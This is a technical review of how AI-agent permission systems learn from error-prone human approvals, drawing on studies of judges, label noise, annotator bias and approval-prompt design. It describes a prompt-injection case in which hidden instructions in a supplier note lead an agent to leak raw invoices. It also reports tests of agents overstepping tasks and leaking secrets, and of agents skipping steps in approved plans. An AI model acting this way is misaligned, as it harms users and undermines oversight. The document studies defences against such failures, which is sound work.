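*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) is about when a record of decisions is enough to prove that someone makes systematic mistakes. The main example is New York City judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial and are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will not appear in court. Rambachan proves that no test is possible without two kinds of assumption. If every recorded characteristic might affect what a judge wants, or if there is no limit on how many of the detained defendants would have appeared in court, any set of decisions is compatible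 with accurate predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about wants and biases supports a similar conclusion.

The first assumption specifies which characteristics may affect preferences. The second limits what the missing outcomes could be, and differences in leniency help here too. Suppose network commands of a certain kind are assigned to approvers at random. A lenient approver denies 2% of them, and another 0.2% run and do harm, so at most 2.2% are harmful. A strict approver denies 40%, and 0.2% run and do harm. Because assignment is random, the 2.2% limit applies to the strict approver's commands too. So at most 2% of those commands were both harmful and denied, which is at most 5% of the denials.

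Now suppose the strict approver, who denies commands that do harm at most 5% of the time, also allows a kind of script that does harm 8% of the time. This person would do better to deny more of the scripts and fewer of the commands, whatever else the approver knew. This conclusion depends on the first assumption, which here means that the approver considers scripts and commands equally useful when safe and equally bad when harmful.

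Rambachan looked for such reversals among the 25 judges who had heard the most cases, a total of 243,118 cases. At least 20% of these judges made systematic mistakes, even when the analysis allowed for them treating defendants differently by race and age. The figure would have been 48% without a correction for testing many judges. The mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, whom the judges treated as more alike than they were.

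Letting an algorithm decide only those cases did at least as well as the judges and improved the worst-case result by up to 20%. If the algorithm decided every case, the worst-case result could be up to 25% worse, depending on how one weighs detention against missed court dates. So if an approver errs on one kind of request, that is a reason to automate decisions on that kind, but not necessarily on the rest.

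### Why agreement with past approvals misleads

Developers who skip the audit often measure how well a policy agrees with past decisions instead. The table shows this agreement for three policies in the example of 10,000 requests, first using approver A's answers and then approver B's.

| Policy | Actual errors | Agreement with A | Agreement with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 90.0% | 93.1% |
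| Allows everything | 150 | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Trained on B | 950 | 82.4% | 95.6% |

Agreement with A ranks the policies correctly, but agreement with B reverses the order. A developer who chose by agreement with B would rank the policy with 950 errors first, the one that allows everything second, and the one that is always right last.

More generally, a policy is wrong when it agrees with an approver's mistaken decision or disagrees with a correct one. If the approver errs on a share e of requests and the policy disagrees with the approver on a share g, the policy's error rate can be anywhere from |e − g| to e + g, provided the sum is at most 1. For the policy trained on B, that range is 2.5% to 11.4%. Locating the actual rate within the range, here 9.5%, requires audit labels.

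### What the tests of two automated approvers measured

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* reports that its permission predictor was 85.1% accurate on 7,563 decisions in which 181 people had chosen "always share" or "never share". A prediction counted as accurate if it matched the person's choice. This suits the researchers' aim of predicting preferences, but it does not show how often the predictor would make the right decision.

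Participants had allowed 69.3% of these requests, so a program that always allowed them would have had the same accuracy. The predictor's accuracy was 66.9% without the person's earlier decisions. With that history, it still allowed 15.2% of the requests people had refused and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. On the quarter of requests where it was most confident, its accuracy was 94.4%.

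The same study shows why matching people's choices is not enough. The researchers had established which data each tool needed and included some requests for unnecessary data. Sharing too much was substantially more common than sharing too little, and only 3% of participants never shared unnecessary data. Participants agreed to share unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and 38% of the time when they did not.

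These departures from what the tools needed followed a pattern. Participants overshared the name of a workspace, whose purpose may have been unclear to them, in 88.9% of cases, but withheld Social Security numbers in 46.3% of cases. Not all of these refusals are false denials, since a person may prefer to go without a service. The study judged decisions by what the tool needed, not by what a fully informed user would want.

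The predictor's disagreements with users also followed a pattern. It refused 28.3% of the financial requests that people had allowed, and 87.5% of those for payment details. In the social domain, it allowed 23.3% of the requests that people had refused. Its overall accuracy of 85.1% does not show these differences between types of request.

In OpenAI's convenience test, Auto-review accepted 99.1% of the requests that users had approved (Trębacz et al.). A reviewer that accepted everything would have scored 100%. If 1% of the approved requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would have scored 99.0%, slightly worse than Auto-review. OpenAI also reports an approval rate of 99.93% for all actions, but that figure includes actions that Auto-review never judged because they stayed inside the sandbox.

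OpenAI tested Auto-review's safety on synthetic cases because its traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Using synthetic cases also keeps users' mistakes out of the reference answers. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overstepped its task, for example by sending data somewhere it shouldn't. It denied 99.3% of the cases in which hostile text had led the agent to run an attacker's code, leak secrets or upload files. It scored 96.1% on a third test, but that test counted a session as caught if Auto-review would have rejected any action in it.

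The share of dangerous requests that Auto-review would miss in real use depends on how common each type is. If nine in ten came from agents overstepping their tasks and the rest from hostile text, it would miss 8.8% of them at these rates. With the proportions reversed, it would miss 1.6%. Synthetic cases do not show which mix is closer to real use.

The results also depended on the answer key. When the hostile-text test included destructive deletions and data tampering, the score fell from 99.3% to 90.2%. Auto-review had mostly allowed the extra cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed. Some of these apparent false approvals may be mistakes in the answer key.

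An audit could connect the two tests. Auto-review rejects about nine of every 1,000 requests that users approve, few enough for an expert to examine each one and decide whether the user or Auto-review was wrong. The audit would also need to check at least a random sample of the rest, because a danger that both the user and Auto-review missed would count as agreement. This would have happened with 110 of the commands in Anthropic's experiment.

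## Correcting the labels and the model

Once an audit has shown how often an approver errs on each kind of request, a developer can work out how much each decision is worth as evidence. By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that a request is safe by

P(allow | safe) / P(allow | dangerous),

and a denial multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by

P(deny | dangerous) / P(deny | safe).

Approver B allows 99% of familiar safe commands and 90% of familiar dangerous ones, so B's approval multiplies the odds of safety by only 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, while a denial multiplies the odds of danger by 0.10/0.01 = 10. B allows 40% of unfamiliar safe commands and 10% of unfamiliar dangerous ones, so an approval multiplies the odds of safety by 0.40/0.10 = 4, and a denial multiplies the odds of danger by 0.90/0.60 = 1.5.

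| Command | B's decision | Chance of danger before the decision | Chance of danger after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Allow | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Familiar | Deny | 1.1% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar | Allow | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Unfamiliar | Deny | 5.6% | 8.1% |

One denial of a familiar command outweighs 24 approvals of it by other, independent approvers like B, because 1.1^24 is slightly less than 10.

The right response to a decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a false approval is ten times as bad as a false denial, a command should be denied when the chance that it is dangerous is above 1 in 11, or 9.1%. In that case, the developer should accept B's denials of familiar commands but overrule B's denials of unfamiliar ones.

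### Correcting the training loss

Training a policy means adjusting it to reduce a *loss*, a penalty for predictions that disagree with the labels. Ordinary training treats every approval as proof of safety. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to build known error rates into the loss.

In *forward correction*, the policy outputs p, the probability that a request is safe. Before comparing p with the record, the training program converts it into a predicted approval rate, which for B and familiar commands is

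0.99p + 0.90(1 − p).

Training then adjusts the policy until the predicted approval rate matches the recorded rate. If B approves a familiar command 90% of the time, the best fit is p = 0, so the policy learns that the command is dangerous. After training, the developer drops the conversion and uses p directly.

*Backward correction* changes the loss. When B has allowed a familiar command, the new loss is 1.11 times the usual loss for a safe label minus 0.11 times the usual loss for a dangerous one. When B has denied it, the new loss is 11 times the usual loss for a dangerous label minus 10 times the usual loss for a safe one. Averaged over B's errors, these weights give the same loss as correct labels would. But weights as large as 11 and −10 let a few denials dominate training. Forward correction worked better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments on images and film reviews with artificially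 corrupted labels.

Both methods require the error rates. Patrini and colleagues also show how to estimate them from the noisy record alone, using the requests whose labels look most certain. They report that this estimate is the weak point of the procedure. It assumes the chance of an error depends only on whether a request is safe or dangerous, which is not true of B. The next table shows what happens in the four-kind example if the policy has plenty of data and can tell all four kinds apart.

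| Error rates used in the correction | Errors of the policy trained on B |
|---|---|
| None | 950 |
| Estimated from the clearest cases in B's record | 950 |
| Audited, one pair of rates for all requests | 950 |
| Audited, separate pairs for familiar and unfamiliar requests | 0 |

The clearest cases are familiar safe commands, which B allows 99% of the time, and unfamiliar dangerous ones, which B allows 10% of the time. Based on these cases, we would estimate that B rarely errs on any kind of command.

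The audit in the third row correctly finds that B allows 63% of dangerous requests and denies 6% of safe ones. Correcting for these average error rates raises the approval rate a command needs to pass from 50% to 79%. Familiar dangerous commands still pass, with an approval rate of 90%, and unfamiliar safe commands still fail, with an approval rate of 40%. If the correction uses separate error rates for familiar and unfamiliar commands, a familiar command needs an approval rate of 94.5% and an unfamiliar one needs 25%, and all four kinds of command are classified correctly.

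Developers therefore need an error model for each group whose error rates differ. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies a similar correction to reinforcement learning for language models. Its experiments estimate a single pair of error rates for all prompts, and the paper leaves separate rates for different types of prompt to future work. The method would have the same flaw as the third row if developers applied it to approvals in that form.

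Fitting a separate error model for each group of commands requires more audit labels. A random audit of 500 requests from the example would contain about five familiar dangerous commands and two or three unfamiliar ones, far too few to measure B's false approval rates. Planted test prompts can supply more of both. The groups must also separate commands that B treats differently. If B trusts `npm` commands more than other familiar commands, a single pair of error rates for all familiar commands will be wrong for both `npm` and the rest.

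### How small errors in the rates grow

Suppose the policy cannot tell safe familiar commands from dangerous ones. The developer can still estimate what share of them is safe. If the approver allows a share q of the group, the safe share is

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − d),

where a and d are again the rates of false approval and false denial. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by writing the observed share as a mixture of correct and mistaken results, then solving for the true share.

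B allows 98.9% of familiar commands. With the true rates, the formula gives (0.989 − 0.90) / (0.99 − 0.90) = 98.9%, which is correct. If the audit measures B's approval rate for safe commands as 98% instead of 99%, the formula gives 0.089/0.08, or 111%.

A developer who gets an impossible share can at least tell that something is wrong. An error of one point in the other direction gives 89%, which looks plausible but implies that about 1,000 of the 9,100 familiar commands are dangerous, when the real number is 100.

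The cause is the denominator, 1 − a − d, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect approver and 0 for one whose decisions are unrelated to danger. Approver B's J is 0.09 for familiar commands and 0.30 for unfamiliar ones, while approver A's is 0.80. The correction magnifies an error in the measured approval rate for safe commands roughly in proportion to 1/J. For unfamiliar commands, the same one-point errors move the estimated safe share from 94% to 91% or 98%.

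Yes-or-no decisions about commands that the policy can tell apart are less sensitive to errors in the same rate. If the rate is off by one percentage point, the approval rate that a familiar command needs moves from 94.5% to 94% or 95%. Both thresholds still fall between the approval rates of the dangerous commands (90%) and the safe ones (99%).

Medical data show how uncertain the correction can be even with a good test. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a test with a J of about 0.91. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with anything from zero to almost 10%. The estimate was this uncertain mainly because only 32 uninfected people had been available to measure the test's false alarms.

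Borrowing error rates from another group is riskier still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied AI judges that grade other AI models' answers. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them could make the less accurate model appear better with high confidence. In a simulation, the shared correction was worse than no correction when the difference in J was large enough. A developer who measures error rates on file edits and applies them to network commands takes the same risk.

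### Combining a small audit with many approvals

In the familiar group, estimating the share of commands that are dangerous takes fewer audits if the developer ignores B's approvals than if the developer corrects them. The developer could estimate this share to within about one percentage point by auditing about 420 randomly chosen familiar commands. To get the same precision from the Rogan-Gladen formula, the developer would need to know B's approval rate for safe commands to within 0.09 percentage points, which would take about 47,000 audited safe commands.

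Another method, called PPI++, starts from the audit and uses the approvals only to refine it:

estimated safe share = safe share in the audit + λ × (approval rate in the whole log − approval rate in the audit).

If the audit happened to include too many requests that the approver denied, the second term compensates. λ depends on how closely the approvals track the audit labels. If they hardly do, λ is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the one from the audit alone, with no small denominator to magnify errors. In most of Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ remained reliable where the Rogan-Gladen formula with shared error rates failed. PPI++ needs audit labels for a random sample of requests from every group it is applied to.

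How much auditing this saves depends on the correlation r between approvals and the right answers. With a large log and the best λ, the approvals reduce the variance of the estimate by a fraction r². Suppose approver A judges requests that a classifier has flagged, and half of them are dangerous. Then r is 0.8, and 360 audited requests combined with A's approvals give as precise an estimate as 1,000 audited requests alone.

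For B's familiar commands, r is 0.09, so 9,100 approvals reduce the number of audit labels needed by less than 1%. For unfamiliar commands, the reduction is 2%. Even A's approvals would reduce the number by only about 10% in the original mix, where 1.5% of requests are dangerous. Most of A's denials in that mix are mistakes because safe requests far outnumber dangerous ones.

### Why agreement between approvers cannot replace an audit

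Audits are expensive, so developers may hope to learn who is accurate by comparing several approvers' answers. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two steps that it alternates between, which for approvals would be:

1. Given current guesses about which requests are dangerous, estimate each approver's rates of false approval and false denial.
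2. Given those rates, recalculate the probability that each request is dangerous, with more weight on the answers of approvers who seem more accurate.

The first guesses can come from a majority vote, and the steps repeat until the numbers settle.

This can work because, if approvers err independently once the truth is fixed, only the truth can make their answers rise and fall together. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that the covariance between approvers j and k is then

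C = μ(1 − μ) × Jⱼ × Jₖ,

where μ is the share of requests that are safe and each J is one approver's Youden's J. Three approvers give three such covariances, and with one further statistic these determine μ and each approver's accuracy, provided that the approvers are known to do better than chance.

When the assumption holds, the gain can be large. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three annotators per item whose error rates depended on the item's true class. Majority voting recovered 79.4% of the labels, while Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1%.

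The answers of approvers like B are also correlated because of familiarity. If three of them judge all 10,000 requests and the method has enough data to estimate everything precisely, it produces the middle column of this table.

| | Dawid and Skene's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that are dangerous | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| Dangerous requests that each approver denies | 63% | 37% |
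| Safe requests that each approver denies | 1.2% | 6.1% |

The method's "dangerous" class consists mostly of unfamiliar requests, because approvers tend to deny those together. The approvers therefore look much more accurate than they are. The estimated model exactly reproduces the pattern of agreement among the three approvers, so the mistake can't be detected from their answers. The model's final labels are the same as the majority's, so it corrects none of the majority's errors.

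In this example, the developer could remove the problem by running the method separately on familiar and unfamiliar requests, since B-type approvers err independently within each kind. But the developer would have to know beforehand that familiarity was the shared influence on their errors. If approvers also overlook dangers hidden in scripts, the same failure would recur within each kind.

*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) states that agreement among annotators can reveal their error rates relative to some hidden factor they respond to, but their answers cannot show whether that factor is the truth. This problem arose with AI models when *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate a ceiling on how often two models would agree on a false claim. Some pairs exceeded the ceiling because the method had counted shared mistakes as evidence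 of accuracy.

Newer methods avoid some of this overconfidence. When judges agree, *JABER* (2026) treats a correct label and a shared bias as competing explanations, and updates the probability of each as more judgements arrive. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption of independent errors and gives a range of possible answers instead of a single estimate. Outside evidence is still needed to determine which answer is right.

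### Learning the bias together with the preferences

The corrections so far treat the approver's errors as fixed rates. A learner can also model the process that produces the errors and estimate it together with the user's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for simulated people choosing where to eat. One of them sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. The paper's program assigns a probability to each of many combinations of preferences, false beliefs, susceptibility to temptation and random noise, according to how well the combination explains the route.

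In one test, the simulated person ate at the doughnut shop on two trips out of three. The program still estimated a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, whereas a model without temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. People whom Evans and colleagues asked to explain similar routes also rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. That supports the program as a model of how people interpret one another, though people could be wrong about what someone really wants.

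The same approach works for the familiarity-driven approver in the earlier example. The approval rate gives only the sum of a command's value, u, and the effect of the habit, b·f. Suppose an audit finds that a fully familiar command (f = 1) is harmful, and the approver allows it 95% of the time, so u + b = 2.9. Since u is negative for a harmful command, b must be more than 2.9. If the approver allows another fully familiar command 88% of the time, then u + b = 2.0 for that command. Its value must be below −0.9, so it is also harmful, even though the approver usually allows it.

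One audit label was enough here because the example assumes that the approver's habit is equally strong for every familiar command. The exact form of the model may matter less. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that used the wrong formula for a person's short-sightedness still did better than one that assumed no bias.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid choosing a bias model. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan routes through a grid, so that it could learn whatever biases those people had. Because a learner cannot separate biases from wants using behaviour alone, they added one of two assumptions. Either the learner knew what the person wanted in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, or it started by assuming that people plan almost perfectly.

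Averaged over 12 types of simulated person, acting on the inferred wants earned 90% of the maximum reward with the first assumption, about 86% with the second, and close to zero with neither. Assuming Boltzmann rationality earned 80%.

The neural network was also an imperfect planner, and its planning errors hurt the results more than learning the biases helped. For people with no bias, an exact planning model earned 98% and the learned one about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that a practical system will need some knowledge of particular human biases. Approving a command takes no route planning, so these errors might matter less for approvals, but they didn't test that.

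### Experiments with biased preferences

Most recent experiments concern *preference learning*, in which people choose the better of two answers from a language model. The usual training methods assume that these choices contain only random errors. One such method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the model more likely to give the answers people chose.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adds a number for each annotator that measures how much that person favours an irrelevant attribute of an answer. Training estimates these numbers along with the preferences. In the first experiment, 60 simulated annotators favoured answers signed with certain kinds of first name. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of the favoured kinds from about 50% to between 96% and 99%. The corrected version removed 81% to 95% of that shift.

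They also used 30,847 choices by 227 real annotators, who tended to favour longer answers. Ordinary DPO made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of one), and the correction removed about half of the increase. A longer answer is sometimes better, so nobody knows the ideal length, and removing half of the increase is not necessarily a partial failure.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that people's choices reveal each annotator's bias relative to the others, but not the bias they all share. If every annotator's bias rose by some amount and the attribute's true value fell by the same amount, every choice would be just as likely as before. Their method removes the shared bias only because, by default, it keeps the attribute as common as it was in the original model. They suggest that a small set of judgements from people known to be unbiased could set the level instead.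 For approvals, audit labels could do this.

The method also corrects only for attributes that the developer names. Correcting for familiarity, for example, would not remove any tendency to approve long commands without careful review.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give less weight to choices that look biased. For each choice, another language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced it. The training program then sets

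β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(t − D)),

where t is the level of suspicion at which the weight has fallen to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. In the main test, three quarters of the training labels favoured a biased answer. Models trained with a fixed β gave the right answer only about 1.7% of the time, close to what a policy that copies the majority would do. The model with varying weights was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any training.

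The gain depended on whether the judging model recognised the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the model identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types on which it was little better than guessing. If a judging model could recognise mistaken approvals that well, a developer might simply let it review the commands.

Methods that look for suspicious labels without such a judge have achieved less. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated choices whose errors depended on the features of the answers. Its reweighting lowered the error in the direction of the learned preferences from 0.591 with ordinary DPO to 0.566, about 4%, even though the researchers had tuned it on clean data.

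These experiments used simulated people, artificially corrupted labels, or comparisons between pieces of text, not real approvals of agent actions. A comparison gives the annotator two answers to weigh, but a person approving a command may never consider an alternative. It is therefore unknown how much of an approver's bias these methods would remove.

### When to escalate instead

If approvals carry little information about some kind of request, a policy can escalate it to a better source. Suppose a careful reviewer always gives the right answer. Escalating is worthwhile if the review costs less than the expected harm of the best decision without it, which is the smaller of

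P(dangerous) × cost of a false approval and P(safe) × cost of a false denial.

In this example, a false denial counts as a loss of 1 unit and a false approval as a loss of 50. The table shows the results of applying the rule to the 10,000 requests after B has answered them.

| Command | B's decision | Number | Dangerous | Escalate if a review costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Allow | 9,000 | 90 | 0.50 |
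| Familiar | Deny | 100 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Unfamiliar | Allow | 345 | 5 | 0.72 |
| Unfamiliar | Deny | 555 | 45 | 0.92 |

If a review costs 0.6 units, the policy should escalate everything except the familiar commands that B allowed. The reviewer then judges 1,000 requests, stops 60 dangerous ones and releases all 600 safe ones that B had denied. The other 90 dangerous commands still run, because finding each one would take 100 reviews.

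Running each requested command in an isolated copy of the system would be worthwhile if it cost 0.1 units and reliably exposed the danger. Asking a second approver like B would cost less than an expert review but would add almost no evidence, since another approval of a familiar command again multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.1.

The rule also relies on the estimated error rates. If an audit cannot rule out a J of zero for some group, the approvals in that group may be worthless. Fiedler advises then treating every estimate with more caution rather than just switching formulas. For a permission system, that means handling those requests as if nobody had approved them yet.

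## Changing what people are asked to approve

The corrections so far start from decisions people have already made, but a developer can also try to prevent mistakes by changing what people see, how often they decide and what they decide about. Experiments give some support to showing people what an action would do. The evidence for having people review plans is weaker, and user-written rules stopped fewer unwanted actions than case-by-case approval did.

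### Plans instead of single actions

Before a large task, Claude Code can show the user a plan of what it will do, such as which files it will change and how. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, and suggests that they check plans more carefully.

The higher rejection rate doesn't prove that people judge plans more accurately. A plan contains many choices, and a user can reject it over any of them. With 16 choices and an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, a user would reject 39% of plans (1 − 0.97^16), even if they examined each choice no more closely than a prompt. Users may also reject a plan to ask for a change rather than to stop something dangerous. In interviews with ten software practitioners, *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) found that developers tend to request plans for large or unfamiliar work, so there may be more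 to object to.

Measuring accuracy requires plans with known flaws. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The assistant's plans were flawed for the three riskier tasks and sound for the other three. The study scored whether people's trust in each plan was warranted, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.86 for sound plans and 0.14 for flawed ones. People who trusted 86% of plans regardless of quality would get about the same scores.

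About half of the participants could edit the plans, but this didn't make their trust more accurate. Their edits slightly improved the worst plan and made four of the other five worse, including all three sound ones. Reviewing a plan also can't catch mistakes that the agent makes later. In one task the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The task succeeded for 22% to 23% of participants who supervised each step, compared with 3% to 6% of those who didn't.

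Developers don't always read plans closely either. Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the code later.

The researchers then built Waypoint, which marks a plan's assumptions and main decisions so that developers can comment on each one. Sixteen developers planned one software feature with Waypoint and another with the built-in plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. They made 20 requests for tests or other evidence with Waypoint and 6 with plan mode, and took 18 minutes to review and revise a plan with Waypoint, compared with 8 with plan mode. Fifteen of them said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but their scores on a comprehension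 quiz were not reliably higher. The developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan alone. The researchers did not plant flaws in the plans, so the study can't show whether this confidence was justified.

Agents don't always follow the plans that people approve. When agents carried out accepted plans from the built-in modes, they failed to follow 7 of the 18 participant-added requests that the researchers could verify, compared with 2 of 33 for Waypoint plans. Most of the failures under the built-in modes involved tests or other checks that the agent had agreed to perform. An approval policy should therefore not treat approval of a plan as approval of everything the agent does afterwards.

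### Rules that users write in advance

A standing rule can replace hundreds of prompts, but many existing rules are too broad to provide much protection. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some Bash commands. It also reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow interpreters such as `python` or `node`, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, which would mean that almost everyone with a rule has allowed nearly everything, or only of users with rules, which would mean that about half have. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

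Asking people about consequences instead of commands might produce better rules. Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the study of a simulated day described earlier. Its 113 participants all supervised the same 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and seven went beyond them. The study compared three designs:

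- **Case-by-case approval.** The participant allowed or denied every action.
- **Automated review.** A model had decided in advance which actions to allow and which to refer to the participant. It referred ten, including all seven that went beyond the task.
- **User-written rules.** The participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

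| | Case-by-case approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of actions beyond the task that did not run | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, user-written rules blocked a share of unwanted actions 20 percentage points lower than case-by-case approval did (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The share was also 14.5 points lower than under automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead under all three designs.

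Participants deferred most decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Every action involving private information went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked those actions without stopping anything useful. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for that category, but they did not know in advance what the assistant would do.

Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran under user-written rules, participants had approved 133 (90%) at a prompt, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. If participants had approved each action at the same rate as people deciding case by case, this design would have blocked about 61% of unwanted actions, slightly more than case-by-case approval. The shortfall therefore came from participants approving unwanted actions more often at the prompts. The next table shows how often they approved each action when asked.

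| Action beyond the task | Case-by-case approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
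| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The gap remains without the call to the airport, which many users might welcome, with approval rates of 32%, 40% and 61%. A policy trained to copy the majority's case-by-case decisions would allow only the call, while one trained on the majority's decisions under user-written rules would allow everything except the public post. The design of the prompts can therefore change what a policy learns, even if the actions are the same.

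Participants who chose "never" saw no prompts for that category, so those who did see them may have been more lenient than average. That cannot be the whole explanation, because when users wrote rules, 60% of unwanted actions ran, even with the actions blocked by "never" rules counted in the total, compared with 40% when users approved actions case by case. Writing rules may have made people feel protected, but the study didn't test this.

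Yan assigned some later participants only to the user-written rules to enlarge that group. The gap was similar, at 25 points, among the 94 people recruited before that. The study covers only one short simulated day with no real consequences. The three designs also differ in several ways, so the result doesn't show that writing rules is harmful in itself. Narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one named person, might work better than four broad categories.

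### Showing what an action will do

Some actions are dangerous only because of what the agent did earlier, which an ordinary approval prompt doesn't show. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the user has no reason to refuse.

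The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per kind. Each person judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
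| The same information, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the final prompt would state that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user would then decide whether this broke the instructions.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect lowered harmful approvals by a further 8 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 20 points to an increase of 4. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two prompts.

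People also denied more harmless requests, so part of the improvement could come from greater strictness. But under the bell-curve model from the section on alert triage, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 with the first prompt to 1.8 with the last, which means people became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, which is far more than in ordinary work. If the same error rates applied to 10,000 requests of which 100 were harmful, the last prompt would lead to about 31 fewer false approvals and about 580 more false denials than the first. That would be worthwhile only if a false approval were at least 19 times as bad as a false denial, even ignoring the extra reading time. People would probably also miss a larger share of harmful requests if such requests were rare.

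The statement of effects has to come from software that tracks what the agent has done, and this software can be wrong. In a separate test, the researchers' version flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed seven, and reported that there was too little evidence to judge the other six. The researchers have not yet tested whether people notice an incorrect statement.

### Fewer prompts

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each unnecessary prompt uses up attention that a person may later need for a dangerous request. It compares two hypothetical systems, one that asks a person about five actions a day and another that asks about five hundred. The second nominally provides more oversight, but the person is more likely to approve a malicious action without reading it.

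Removing safe prompts also makes dangerous ones more common among those that remain. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and a tool can safely handle 900 of the harmless ones without asking, the proportion of requests shown to the user that are dangerous rises from 1% to 10%. The prevalence effect suggests that people would then catch more of them.

Yan's experiment was a small test of this idea. Automated review cut the prompts from 18 to 10 while still showing participants all seven unwanted actions, but they approved slightly more of these than without it. The difference is small enough to be chance, and a session of a few minutes may be too short for fatigue to matter.

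Someone must also decide which prompts to remove. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers rated the risk of 125 agent actions, and their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52).

Isolated environments, or sandboxes, spare people some of these judgements by limiting the damage an action can do. However, Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes poorly suited to the work contributed to 41 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. The sandboxes blocked legitimate work such as running tests, and the tools then asked for permission to run the command outside the sandbox. Repeated requests led users to switch the protection off. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it.

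An alternative called YoloFS lets the agent run commands but holds back all file changes until the user has reviewed them. The user sees which files changed instead of predicting this from a command. YoloFS still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a password leak.

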